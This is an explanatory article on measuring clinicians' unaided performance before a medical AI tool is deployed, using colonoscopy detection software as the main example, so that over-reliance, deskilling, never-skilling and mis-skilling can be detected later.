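# Measuring clinicians without AI before deployment: baselines for detecting misplaced trust, deskilling and never-skilling

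## What an AI-off baseline is and what it is meant to reveal

An AI-off baseline is a record of how well clinicians perform a defined task without an artificial intelligence (AI) tool. A hospital makes this record before it introduces the tool. By comparing later measurements with the baseline, the hospital can find out whether clinicians rely on the tool too much or too little, and whether they have lost skills they once had. Trainees may have no such record, and the concern for them is that they never acquire the skills.

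A hospital whose endoscopists have always found polyps by eye may ask what to record before it introduces computer-aided detection (CADe), software that analyses live colonoscopy video and marks suspected lesions on the screen. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy recommends that units monitor the indicators a tool is supposed to improve before, during and after its introduction, in its position statement *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* (Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, 2025). For colonoscopy, that means the adenoma detection rate (ADR), the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma, a precancerous growth. In the society's vote, 92% agreed with the recommendation, but it rests on expert opinion because the taskforce had too few prospective studies to grade the evidence formally.

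So the unit should at least record its ADR without the software. If the software then stays on, the ADR a year later reflects both the endoscopist and the software, and their effects can't be separated. Mori and colleagues seem to have this in mind when they add that a washout period, a stretch of work with the AI off, might be needed to see how the tool has affected the endoscopists themselves.

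Unaided performance is performance on a task with the AI switched off or hidden, at any date. Aided performance is performance on the same task with the AI's output visible. An AI-off recheck repeats the baseline measurement, still without the tool, after the tool has gone live. In an invented example, the unit's ADR is 30% before the software arrives, 36% a year later with the software on, and 26% when the unit then turns it off for a while. The 36% is good news for patients examined with the software. The baseline is meant to reveal the drop from 30% to 26%, which may mean that clinicians have lost skill, although a different mix of patients or chance could also produce it.

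The gap between aided and unaided performance is easier to overlook in work that ends in a document, because a supervisor who reads only an AI-assisted document sees only the aided performance. Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Teammate*, cite the case of a second-year resident whose AI-generated note was flawless in structure and detail, but who struggled to explain the reasoning behind it when asked.

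Diagnostic reasoning has no routinely recorded measure like the ADR, so a baseline for it has to be designed. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (Greengrass, 2026) proposes one in which clinicians first work through a set of cases without AI. They receive the evidence in stages, and at each stage they revise how likely they think a diagnosis is and how confident they are. They then work through a comparable set with AI available, including cases in which its output is misleading. Greengrass calls the AI-off pass an anchor, against which the same clinician's later unaided work can be compared. The framework is conceptual and still needs testing, and it leaves out procedural skills, so it would not suit the endoscopy unit as it stands.

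### Trust that does not fit the tool

Trust miscalibration means that clinicians rely on a tool too much or too little, given the quality of its output.

Over-reliance means accepting output that is wrong, especially when the clinician alone would have been right. Mori and colleagues give the example of an endoscopist who treats normal bowel lining as a polyp because the software has marked an irregular light reflection. Over-reliance can also occur when the software marks nothing and the endoscopist assumes there is nothing to find.

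Under-reliance means rejecting correct AI output in cases the clinician would get wrong alone. An endoscopist who has seen the software make mistakes may dismiss a later, correct mark and miss an adenoma. The position statement calls this tendency algorithm aversion.

When a clinician makes a wrong decision after seeing a wrong AI output, over-reliance is only one possible explanation. *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin, 2025) cites a study in which more than a third of advanced medical students missed erroneous answers that a large language model gave to clinical scenarios. Some of those students may have known the right answer but deferred to the model. Others might have lacked the knowledge to answer correctly even without AI. To tell the two groups apart, an examiner needs each student to commit to an answer to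 the same scenario before seeing the model's. Correct decisions need the same caution because, as Greengrass points out, a clinician can accept a right answer by accident.

The adenoma detection rate (ADR) is not much help in detecting misplaced trust, because it is calculated over many patients and doesn't show what the endoscopist would have seen in any one colonoscopy with the software off. A unit that wants to look for misplaced trust therefore has to collect other data as well.

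### Skills lost, never acquired or learned wrong

Deskilling is the loss of an unaided skill a clinician once had. The best-known possible example comes from an observational study at four Polish endoscopy centres, which Zhou (2025) summarised for the American College of Gastroenterology. Experienced endoscopists working without AI found adenomas less often after the tool had become routine than before.

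Never-skilling is the failure to acquire an unaided skill because AI did the work that would have taught it. BMJ's *Don’t let AI steal your first thought* (2026) gives the example of trainees for whom AI always drafts the first differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. These trainees get practice reading such lists but never make one themselves. In a newsletter post, Grover imagines a trainee who performs nearly all early colonoscopies with computer-aided detection (CADe) active. That trainee's aided adenoma detection rate (ADR) might look respectable throughout.

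Mis-skilling is learning a wrong pattern or habit from erroneous AI output. Tsim and colleagues cite an experiment in which medical students who saw misleading AI explanations diagnosed less accurately than students who saw no explanation, and their confidence no longer matched their accuracy. They classify this as mis-skilling, which may overstate the finding slightly because the experiment covered only a single interaction with the AI. It is evidence that wrong explanations mislead students while they are using them, but not that students form a lasting habit.

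Greengrass also blurs the distinction between over-reliance and mis-skilling in one place, by counting clinicians who abandon a correct judgement after wrong advice as evidence of mis-skilling. Under the definitions used here, that is over-reliance, because it happens with the AI on, whereas mis-skilling persists when the AI is off. Greengrass later proposes a stricter and better test, which exposes clinicians to a known error in a controlled way and then checks whether they reproduce it in a matched case with the AI off.

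Deskilling and never-skilling are harder to tell apart because they can look identical on a single unaided test. A clinician who has lost the ability to recognise a rare presentation and one who never had it will both get the case wrong. Greengrass suggests distinguishing them using a finding from memory research, that people tend to relearn forgotten material faster than they learn new material. The deskilled clinician should therefore recover quickly after seeing such cases again, while the never-skilled one should have no such head start. This is a prediction, and applying it requires retraining the clinician. If an earlier record of the clinician's unaided performance exists, it settles the question without retraining.

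### Where the terms come from

Abdulnour and colleagues defined all three skill terms in one sentence of their review in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which UCSF's *Latest Publications on AI in Medical Education* (2025) announced on 20 August. This was before Tyler Berzin and Eric Topol, whom Greengrass credits with introducing the terms together, published their essay *Preserving clinical skills in the age of AI assistance* in *The Lancet* on 18 October 2025. The sentence in the review cites an earlier source, so the terms are probably older than both articles. A term similar to never-skilling was also in use. *AI-induced deskilling in medicine*, a literature review, uses "upskilling inhibition" for the loss of opportunities to acquire skills.

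The definitions agree on deskilling and nearly agree on never-skilling, but they differ slightly on mis-skilling in a way that affects what a baseline can detect. In the extracts that Pakenham-Walsh (2025) circulated to a global health forum, Berzin and Topol describe mis-skilling as adopting errors or bias from AI. Abdulnour and colleagues describe it as the reinforcement of incorrect behaviour. Errors that clinicians adopt from AI are absent from the baseline and appear later. But if AI reinforces errors that clinicians already make, comparing error rates before and after deployment may show no change, even though the clinicians are now more confident in those errors. A baseline that also records confidence might detect this.

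Ke and colleagues then developed the idea of never-skilling in a Perspective in *Nature Medicine* (2026). According to the commentary *AI In Dental Education*, they distinguish never-skilling, which occurs in formative training when AI does too much of the underlying reasoning, from deskilling, which occurs in experienced clinicians who rely on AI for a long time. A news article in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* (JMIR) lists the processes they think cause never-skilling: AI supplies the answers, so students never have to develop the reasoning; they do not learn when to trust an output and when to check it; and they lose the habit of monitoring their own thinking. If this is right, trainees' trust problems and skill problems partly overlap, and a programme that tests only diagnostic accuracy will miss some of them.

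Greengrass disputes the division by seniority, because even a consultant with twenty years of practice can meet a presentation for which they have no "illness script", a mental template that links a disease's causes to its signs. If AI names the disease before the consultant has puzzled over the case, the template may never form. Greengrass calls this script-level never-skilling and acknowledges that it has yet to be tested. It seems plausible, and comparing senior staff only with their own past results would miss it, because a consultant who scored badly on that presentation at baseline and still does would appear unchanged.

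### The reference point each problem needs

What separates these problems in practice is the thing that an assessor has to compare the clinician with.

| Problem | Reference point | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | The clinician's own answer on the same case | Answer before and after seeing AI output that is wrong |
| Under-reliance | The clinician's own answer on the same case | Answer before and after seeing AI output that is right |
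| Deskilling | The clinician's own past | AI-off recheck against the AI-off baseline |
| Never-skilling | Earlier trainees at the same stage | The trainee's unaided performance against that of the earlier group |
| Mis-skilling | The clinician's own past, on cases of a kind the tool gets wrong | Whether the tool's error now appears in unaided work, and whether it did before |

A newcomer has no earlier personal record for comparison, so the unaided performance of earlier trainees serves as a cohort reference. This comparison is weaker because this year's trainees may differ from those of five years ago for reasons unrelated to AI. A cohort reference is also needed when a trainee learns a wrong pattern from the AI tool, because the trainee has no earlier record to check for the error.

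The endoscopy unit therefore needs three different baselines. Its past ADR can support a check for deskilling among established endoscopists. To judge new trainees, it needs the records of earlier trainees, sorted by stage of training. To check for misplaced trust, it needs cases with known answers on which endoscopists commit to their own answer before they see the software's marks.

### How a baseline differs from validation and reader studies

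Hospitals often already hold two other kinds of evidence about a tool, and it is tempting to treat either as a baseline.

A validation study measures the AI's accuracy, which can reveal little about the people who use it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a critical review of the literature, illustrates this with a randomised trial of diagnostic reasoning on written cases. The language model GPT-4 scored 92% by itself. Physicians scored 76% with access to it and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 74% corresponds to an AI-off baseline. Neither physician score could have been worked out from GPT-4's score alone, and the same would apply to a newer model.

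In a reader study, a manufacturer typically recruits clinicians to interpret a set of cases with and without the tool. This comes closer to an AI-off baseline because it measures unaided performance. But the clinicians work at hospitals other than the one deploying the tool, and they read selected cases. The comparison is also too short to show how a year of daily use affects clinicians' skills.

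The colonoscopy trials that Sánchez reviews are larger and better controlled than most reader studies, but their unaided detection rates differ so much that it would be unsafe for a hospital to borrow a baseline from them. In a trial with 685 patients, computer-aided detection (CADe) raised the adenoma detection rate (ADR) from 40.4% to 54.8%. In another, with 1,058 patients, the ADR rose from 20.3% to 29.1%. A hospital whose endoscopists had an unaided ADR of 30% would be well below the first trial's baseline but well above the second's. The gains may not carry over to routine practice either, since Mori and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of non-randomised studies in that setting in which CADe did not improve detection.

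Hospitals still need to validate the tool itself. Sánchez also describes a sepsis-prediction model already in clinical use that did poorly when outside researchers tested it, with an area under the curve of 0.63, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Clinicians who often ignored such a model might be showing good judgement. To conclude that clinicians trust a tool too much or too little, an assessor has to know how often it is right on the hospital's own patients and, when judging a single case, whether it was right in that case.

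## Why unaided performance must be measured before the tool arrives

A hospital that never recorded a baseline can still switch the AI off a year later and compare its clinicians' aided and unaided work. But this comparison will mismeasure what the tool adds if the clinicians' own skill has changed during the year, and simple algebra gives the size of the error.

### What a later comparison mixes together

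Let B0 be unaided performance before the tool arrives, B1 unaided performance at some later date, and A1 aided performance at that same later date. Without a baseline the hospital knows only A1 and B1, so it takes the benefit to be A1 − B1. Subtracting B0 from both numbers leaves the difference between them unchanged:

A1 − B1 = (A1 − B0) − (B1 − B0)

Here A1 − B0 is the real gain, the improvement over the clinicians' performance before they had the tool, and B1 − B0 is the change in their skill. When skill falls, B1 − B0 is negative, so subtracting it makes the apparent benefit larger than the real gain.

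Suppose clinicians diagnose 80% of cases correctly before the tool arrives. A year later, they diagnose 84% correctly with it and 76% without it. The tool appears to add 8 points, but accuracy is only 4 points higher than before it arrived. The other 4 points make up for skill the clinicians have lost. The table compares this example with three others, all invented.

| Scenario | B0 | B1 | A1 | Apparent benefit (A1 − B1) | Real gain (A1 − B0) | Change in skill (B1 − B0) |
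|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill falls a little | 80% | 76% | 84% | 8 | 4 | −4 |
| Skill stays the same | 80% | 80% | 84% | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Skill improves | 80% | 82% | 84% | 2 | 4 | +2 |
| Skill falls a lot | 80% | 70% | 78% | 8 | −2 | −10 |

The apparent benefit is 8 points whether skill falls a little or a lot, but when it falls a lot, patients do worse with the tool than they did before it was introduced. Only B0, the unaided performance measured before deployment, distinguishes the two cases. The tool also looks least useful in the scenario where clinicians have learned from it.

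The equation always holds, but B1 − B0 measures a change in skill only if the cases at both dates are comparable. If the later patients are harder to diagnose, A1 and B1 both drop. The difference between them may barely change, while the real gain and the change in skill both look worse than they are. The later side-by-side comparison is therefore still useful when there is a baseline. A1 − B1 also measures what patients would lose if the hospital switched the tool off tomorrow.

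### What follows for randomised trials

Randomised trials can have the same problem. When a trial randomises patients and the same endoscopists examine both groups, randomisation makes the two groups of patients similar, but the endoscopists' unaided performance can still change during the trial because they also work with the AI. Such a trial estimates A1 − B1. If B1 has fallen below B0, the AI-off arm no longer represents ordinary care and the trial overestimates the AI's benefit.

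Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, raise this possibility about earlier trials of CADe. They ran the Polish study, in which the ADR without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after the software arrived. In the later period, the ADR with the software on was 25.3%, about 3 points below the unaided rate before the software arrived. Anyone who looked only at the later period would conclude that the software added about 3 points.

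Of these three differences, only the 6-point fall in unaided detection is clearly larger than chance would produce. The adjusted odds ratio for aided colonoscopies compared with those done before the software was introduced was 0.80 (95% confidence interval 0.63 to 1.02), which is compatible with no change. The software's 3-point advantage could be anything from about 1.5 points worse to 7.5 points better, based on a rough calculation from the published counts.

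Spadaccini, Menini and colleagues (2025), in *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy*, describe a meta-analysis of 44 randomised trials in which the adenoma detection rate rose from 36.7% to 44.7% with computer-aided detection. If the same 6-point fall happened in the AI-off arms of other trials, it would account for most of that 8-point gain, but nobody has shown that it did. The Polish authors repeated the suggestion and called their work hypothesis-generating in their reply to letters from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) and others, which the journal printed under the study's own title.

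Many studies outside trials compare aided colonoscopies with colonoscopies from before the software arrived, so they estimate A1 − B0. They offer an indirect test of whether exposure has lowered performance in the AI-off arms of trials, because if it has, these studies should find smaller gains than the trials do. Wei, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Colonoscopy in Real-World Clinical Practice*, pooled twelve non-randomised studies, ten of which used only historical controls. The ADR was 36.3% with CADe and 35.8% without it. The pooled risk ratio of 1.13 looks more favourable than those percentages because the pooling method gives small studies more weight than a simple count of patients would.

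The overall result is consistent with the argument, but the individual studies' results vary too much to support it strongly. Five of the ten studies with historical controls found gains of 6 to 16 points, which would be odd if the benefit in trials were mostly an artefact. The largest study found a fall from 35.2% to 30.3%. The one study that relied entirely on concurrent controls found a gain of 6.5 points, and *Artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy improves adenoma detection rates in routine colonoscopy practice*, a separate study with concurrent controls, also reports an improvement.

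Trials differ from routine work in other ways too. Wei and colleagues suggest that endoscopists may perform differently when they know researchers are watching. Patel and colleagues, whose own meta-analysis MDedge reported, think endoscopists outside trials feel less pressure to show that the AI helps. Either effect could make the AI's benefit look larger in trials than in routine work, even if nobody had lost any skill.

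A better test would record each endoscopist's ADR before anyone uses the software, then randomise endoscopists or whole centres so that some never use it during the trial. The argument would be confirmed if the exposed endoscopists' AI-off ADR fell below both their own earlier rate and the unexposed group's rate. If it matched both, the argument would fail, at least for that software and that length of exposure. Researchers with data from completed trials could also plot the AI-off arm's ADR by date, which would require no new patients. If exposure erodes unaided skill, that rate should fall as the trial goes on.

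The closest study to such a test so far goes against the argument. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed a single centre that installed CADe in half of its endoscopy rooms, so that aided and unaided work ran side by side for three years. Unaided detection did not decline, and endoscopists who had started with an ADR of at least 25% improved in the rooms without CADe.

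Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, object that endoscopists may improve over three years anyway, which could hide a loss. The objection is fair, but unaided results stayed flat among the endoscopists with lower starting rates. For improvement to have hidden a loss in that group, the two would have had to cancel out almost exactly, which is possible but somewhat unlikely.

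Pedersen and colleagues found no lasting change in their Norwegian trial, but they measured unaided performance after removing the software completely. In the AI-off arm of an ordinary trial, endoscopists keep using the software between unaided cases. If exposure to the software reduces unaided performance only while it continues, the loss would affect that arm but would have disappeared before the Norwegian measurements began. It is therefore still unclear whether exposure worsens performance in control arms, and it would be premature to discount the published trials on that basis.

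### Why the substitutes fail

Clinicians' results with the tool can stay high while their unaided skill falls, as long as the tool catches what they miss. Aided results are therefore a poor substitute for an unaided baseline, though they are the most tempting one because hospitals collect many of them anyway.

An experiment outside medicine found such a gap. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, describes a randomised trial by the AI company Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the engineers who had used the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. The assistant group did especially badly at diagnosing errors in code. The trial tested what people learned from one unfamiliar task, so it is closer to never-skilling than to deskilling, but it shows that someone can complete work without acquiring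 the understanding it would normally require.

If a hospital instead asks its clinicians whether they feel less sharp, the answer may be unreliable, according to *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* (Macnamara, Berber and colleagues, 2024). The paper's argument starts from the finding that skills fade with disuse, and that those requiring thought fade more than mainly physical ones. People can stop using part of a skill while still doing the task as a whole. The paper cites a study of pilots who had learned to fly manually and then spent most of their careers with a high level of automation. Their hand control and instrument scanning were rusty but largely intact, while they had much more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising failed instruments.

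AI assistants take over more of the thinking than an autopilot does, so Macnamara and colleagues expect a larger loss of skill. They also expect people to overlook it. Surgeons who haven't operated for a year know they are out of practice, but those who operate every week with an AI assistant, and whose patients do well, have no such warning. They may never ask themselves how well they would choose a technique or find their way around the anatomy without the assistant.

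Much of this is theory, as the paper's authors make clear. In 2024 they knew of no research on how AI assistants affect their users' skills. Data support both the link between disuse and declining skill and the decline among pilots, but applying these findings to AI is an extrapolation, and the claim that experts won't notice their own decline is a conjecture. The Polish study can't test that conjecture because its data came from endoscopy reports, not from endoscopists' assessments of their own performance. Lenharo mentions a US survey in which 77% of physicians worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI, but physicians can worry about skill loss in general without noticing it in themselves.

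Self-assessment is also unreliable because chance variation can hide a decline in performance. An endoscopist who performs 40 colonoscopies a month finds adenomas in about 11 patients at an adenoma detection rate (ADR) of 28%, and in about 9 at 22%. Chance alone typically moves the monthly count by about 3 in either direction, and the endoscopist can't tell at the time that an adenoma was missed. Robert Wachter, who heads the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, says in Rosenbluth's *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?* that the loss is plain in data from thousands of procedures, but he doubts that individual doctors would notice it.

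Another substitute is to switch the tool off for a few months and use clinicians' performance then as a late baseline. This might work if lost skill returns quickly, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once clinicians stop using the software. But a hospital can't tell whether its clinicians have fully recovered unless it knows how good they were before.

Old records are a much better option where they exist, because researchers can analyze unaided work after the tool has arrived. The Polish researchers collected data in 2022 on colonoscopies going back to September 2021, before the software arrived. But old records contain only what someone thought to write down. The Polish data did not include withdrawal times, which measure how long endoscopists spend inspecting the bowel while withdrawing the scope, so the researchers could not check whether endoscopists had begun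 to hurry.

### Whether the lost skill still matters

This assumes that a fall in unaided skill is worth detecting, and Wachter thinks the big question will be whether such a fall matters. New technology has often made old skills obsolete without harm. Many doctors today would struggle to examine a patient's heart and lungs without a stethoscope, which eighteenth-century doctors had to do.

In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at The MetroHealth System, describes a more recent case. He once worried that younger surgeons, who had trained in keyhole and robotic surgery, would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Over the next 15 to 20 years, the technology improved enough that surgeons could deal with many of those complications without opening the abdomen.

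The decline of open surgery is a good example, but it supports a narrower claim than "lost skills don't matter". Open surgery became less necessary because surgeons became able to treat failures of the new methods with those same methods, which took well over a decade. Until then, patients with complications still needed a surgeon who could perform open surgery.

The objection also depends on a comparison with the past. In a reaction published by the Science Media Centre, one expert summed up one side of the debate as "who cares if more cancer is identified". If "more" means more than before the tool arrived, the claim is that A1 exceeds B0, and in the Polish study it did not. Even a hospital that is willing to let its clinicians lose a skill needs the baseline to show that its patients are no worse off.

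Van de Sande and colleagues defend a more careful version of the objection. They argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, clinicians turn their attention to other parts, which they call skill reallocation. An endoscopist with CADe might spend less effort scanning each frame and more on exposing the whole bowel lining. They consider this unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills clinicians need when the AI is absent, degraded or misleading. They also say the Polish study shows reallocation already happening. That goes too far, because the study found a drop in one skill but did not measure whether attention had moved to another.

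Outages are the most obvious reason to keep unaided skills, but in the invented example where skill falls a little, they would have to affect half of all cases to cancel the tool's average benefit. Clinicians in that example originally get 80% of cases right, then 84% with the tool and 76% without it. If the tool works for 99% of cases, they get 83.9% right overall. Macnamara and colleagues list offline tools among the reasons to maintain skills, but they give no figures on how often outages occur. Outages matter more when work can't wait. An endoscopy unit can usually postpone a routine colonoscopy until the software is back, but an emergency department has to treat its patients without it.

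Clinicians can also lose the tool for longer, because a contract ends or they move to a hospital that doesn't have it. Wachter thinks that even perfect tools would leave this danger during the present transition, while some health systems have AI and others don't. Eric Poon of Duke Health says in Tanner's article, "When the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable." Lenharo reports that a group of accountants who lost an automated system after using it for more than a decade had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Their system did not use AI, and accounting isn't medicine, but clinicians could face a similar problem if their hospital changes supplier.

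The most persuasive reply is that clinicians need to recognise AI errors, because that need applies every day the tool is on. Omer Ahmad, a gastroenterologist at University College Hospital in London, points out in Rosenbluth's article that algorithms are trained on data from a particular time and may do worse as conditions change. Even different ceiling lights can make the output completely wrong. He asks how he is meant to catch such errors if he has lost the skill.

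How much skill an endoscopist needs depends on the kind of error that computer-aided detection (CADe) makes. When CADe marks a harmless fold, the endoscopist only has to judge a spot already on the screen. When it misses an adenoma, the endoscopist will find it only by continuing to search, a skill that the software makes it easy to neglect. CADe also can't help with parts of the bowel that the endoscopist never brings into view.

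The objection therefore applies to a skill if clinicians have another safe way to manage when the tool fails, and if something other than that skill would reveal the tool's errors. Open surgery now meets those conditions for many complications. Searching for lesions that the software misses and judging whether its marks are right do not meet them. The objection also does not apply to urgent tasks that clinicians must perform even when the tool is down, or to the reasoning they need for a disease too new to appear in its training data.

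## Choosing the skills, the measures and the cases

Clinicians do more without AI than a hospital can record, so the hospital has to choose which skills to include in its baseline. A skill belongs there if the AI tool will take over at least part of it, failing at it would harm patients, and clinicians will still need it when the tool is off or wrong.

"Take over" should include skills that clinicians may stop using. CADe doesn't look behind folds in the bowel, but an endoscopist who has got used to waiting for its marks may look behind fewer folds. So a baseline for CADe should cover exposing the bowel lining as well as searching the part in view. Steering the scope to the caecum, the far end of the large bowel, fails the rule because the software doesn't help with it. A unit might still record how often its endoscopists reach the caecum, because if that rate falls at the same time as the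 ADR, the cause is probably something other than the software, such as patients who are harder to examine or worse bowel preparation.

A tool can affect one part of a clinician's job and leave the rest alone. Macnamara and colleagues list several skills involved in reading an image: telling similar abnormalities apart, grading their severity, assessing tissue density, measuring tumours and spotting subtle abnormalities. Software that only highlights suspicious regions takes over the spotting, so the hospital needs a baseline for that skill. If the hospital later buys a version that also measures and grades, it needs a baseline for those skills too, before the new version arrives. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* recommends more broadly that surgical training should maintain and periodically assess competence without AI. Knowing which skills a tool takes over helps to decide which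 competence to assess.

### What the airline pilots could still do

Macnamara and colleagues cite a study of airline pilots that illustrates why the choice of sub-skill matters. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator and took away their automation piece by piece. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours.

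The pilots' manual flying skills were mostly intact. With the autopilot and flight director (a display that shows pilots which control inputs to make) turned off, they went off course in 1 of 48 assignments while arriving at the airport and strayed more than 300 feet from the assigned altitude in 5 of 48. Only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practised flying this way.

The researchers then had the pilots navigate by radio beacons, without the computer that normally tracks the route. All 16 had trained on beacons, but none still practised with them. Fifteen tuned the equipment correctly and fifteen reached the beacon. But four set the wrong course for the final approach, seven misplaced the point where they should have abandoned the landing, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error.

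Nearly all the pilots would have passed a test that checked only whether they could operate the beacon equipment. They had trouble working out where the aircraft was and what had to happen next.

The instrument failures show something similar within a single event. The researchers secretly disabled the warning system and gave each pilot a false altitude reading. All 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, so a test that scored only noticing the problem would have given them all full marks. But only 11 checked the other altimeters, and 12 followed the faulty one until they were more than 300 feet off their assigned altitude.

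Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once, so they lacked the earlier scores that this kind of baseline provides. The pilots said they had trained thoroughly, so loss of skill is a reasonable explanation, but some may never have been very good at beacon navigation. The thinking tasks may also have been harder than the flying tasks to begin with. Macnamara and colleagues describe the results as "major declines", which a single measurement can't establish.

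Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots every two minutes or so what they were thinking about. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). The researchers suspect that these pilots had stopped following the flight when the computer was controlling it, and so had lost practice. But they may just have been less attentive that day.

The lesson for hospitals is to divide a task into steps and score each separately, especially the steps that involve keeping track, noticing a conflict and working out what to do about it. The cases used to test these steps can come from four places.

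### Routine quality records

Many departments already collect data on their clinicians' work. To turn these records into a baseline, an endoscopy unit picks a period before it starts using the AI software, sets the rules for which colonoscopies count, and calculates each endoscopist's rate. For the adenoma detection rate (ADR), the unit also has to match endoscopy reports to pathology results, because only a pathologist can confirm that a polyp is an adenoma.

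The Norwegian endoscopy registry, Gastronet, avoids that step by using the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Pedersen and colleagues, who used this rate in their trial, say that it correlates with the ADR. Besides adenomas, it counts serrated polyps, some of which can become cancerous. But endoscopists estimate the size themselves, by comparing the polyp with an instrument such as a biopsy forceps, so the rate would rise if they began to call 4 mm polyps 5 mm.

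Routine records are useful mainly because they describe real patients, examined by clinicians who weren't sitting a test. They are also cheap. Their main problem is case mix. In the Norwegian colonoscopies done without AI, endoscopists found a polyp of 5 mm or more in 54.8% of patients under surveillance for earlier polyps or cancer, but in only 15.0% of those with inflammatory bowel disease. If a tenth of an endoscopist's caseload shifted from surveillance patients to patients with inflammatory bowel disease, the endoscopist's detection rate would fall by about 4 percentage points with no change in skill.

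Rates also vary widely between individuals. Among the 13 Norwegian endoscopists, they ranged from 12% to 46% before the software arrived, and one of the less experienced had the highest rate. A departmental average would therefore be little use for judging any one endoscopist, and even individual rates may reflect differences in the patients each one sees.

Routine records also can't show what clinicians missed. Colonoscopy misses roughly 22–26% of adenomas, according to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer Through AI-Enhanced Liquid Biopsy, Endoscopy* (Saridakis, Mavroudis and Souglakos, 2026). So some patients whose records show no adenoma will have had one.

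For rare conditions, the records accumulate too slowly to be much use on their own. *Look how far we have come*, an overview of Australian training for people who read mammograms, gives a rate of about 8 to 15 cancers per 1,000 women screened in high-income countries. An audit can take several years to collect enough cancers to classify one reader.

### Silent running

In silent running, the AI processes real cases but the hospital hides its output from the clinicians, who work as usual. The system stores each of its answers with the time and the software version, so the hospital has two independent answers for the same patient, one from the clinician and one from the AI.

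*Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (Xu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan for introducing osteoporosis software that includes a silent phase, in which the system would run without affecting care and log how often its proposals disagreed with clinicians' decisions. The plan is only a design, and it is meant to test the software. But the log would also contain the clinicians' unaided answers, so a hospital that runs the software silently for its own safety checks could get much of a baseline with little extra work.

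A disagreement rate doesn't show whether the clinician or the AI was right, though. Someone has to settle the disagreements, using pathology, follow-up or a panel of experts. Checking only those cases and counting every agreement as correct makes both the clinician and the AI look better than they are.

Suppose a radiologist reads 1,000 X-rays and finds 40 real fractures. The software flags another 8 that the radiologist missed, and experts confirm them. The radiologist seems to have found 40 of 48 fractures, or 83%. If there were 12 more fractures that both missed, the true figure is 40 of 60, or 67%. To estimate how many both missed, the experts should also review a random sample of the X-rays on which neither found a fracture, and scale up the number they find.

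Silent running suits radiology better than endoscopy, because reviewers can re-read an X-ray the next day. If CADe silently marks a polyp that the endoscopist passes over, the patient will have gone home before anyone can take a sample. Reviewers can check the recorded video, but they can't get a pathology result from it. Silent running also won't reveal poor exposure of the lining, because the AI analyses the same video the endoscopist saw.

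The hospital also has to decide beforehand what to do when the hidden output shows something serious that the clinician missed. The patient needs to know, but the clinician's original answer should stay in the baseline, because correcting it would erase the miss.

### Test sets

A test set is a fixed collection of cases with known answers. Breast screening is the field with the most experience of using them. The United Kingdom introduced its scheme, PERFORMS, in 1991. It offers a set twice a year, and all UK breast screening readers have to take part. Australia later developed BREAST. *Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection* (Qenam, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical set as having 60 cases, of which about 20 are confirmed cancers. Readers inspect the images, point to any lesions and get their results as soon as they finish.

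A reader would have to read thousands of ordinary mammograms to see 20 cancers. A test set can present those 20 in one sitting, and everyone reads the same cases, so case mix can't explain a difference between two readers. The hospital can also choose cases that the tool gets wrong, to test the skills clinicians will need when that happens.

Testing readers at their own workplace seems to be good enough. *Radiologist Self-training* compared 325 first-time readings of BREAST sets at workshops with 237 at radiologists' own workplaces, and found no significant overall difference in performance. The radiologists chose where to read, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, but the result is reassuring for a hospital that can't take people off the rota for a day.

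The feedback is more of a problem, because PERFORMS and BREAST exist partly to teach, and teaching changes what a baseline is meant to measure. In 2021, PERFORMS offered an optional set designed to help readers recognise features that do not require further tests. Chen, James and colleagues (2023) report, in an abstract in *Symposium Mammographicum 2023*, that 317 readers took part in the rounds before and after this set, and that their recall rate, the share of cases they would call back for more tests, was significantly lower afterwards.

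That is a good result for a training scheme, but in a baseline it would mean that the first measurement had improved the second, which could hide a loss of skill during the year in between. A hospital should therefore hold back the answers until after the recheck, or use different cases of matched difficulty the second time. Matching the difficulty is hard, so somebody should try out both sets of cases on clinicians outside the comparison.

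### Written and simulated cases

Diagnostic reasoning can't be tested with a set of stored images, so an assessor has to write or simulate the cases. Casner and colleagues' study of pilots is a useful model. They chose an airport that most of the pilots had never flown to, so that the pilots couldn't rely on memory. A member of the research team acted as copilot and carried out routine tasks on request, but didn't point out problems or suggest solutions. The researchers scored specific errors against limits such as 300 feet of altitude, rather than relying on a general impression.

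A clinical version would use patients the clinician hasn't met and release the evidence one piece at a time, as Greengrass proposes. Colleagues who could help would not be in the room. The assessor would decide in advance what counts as an error at each step, such as failing to ask for a test that would rule out a dangerous diagnosis.

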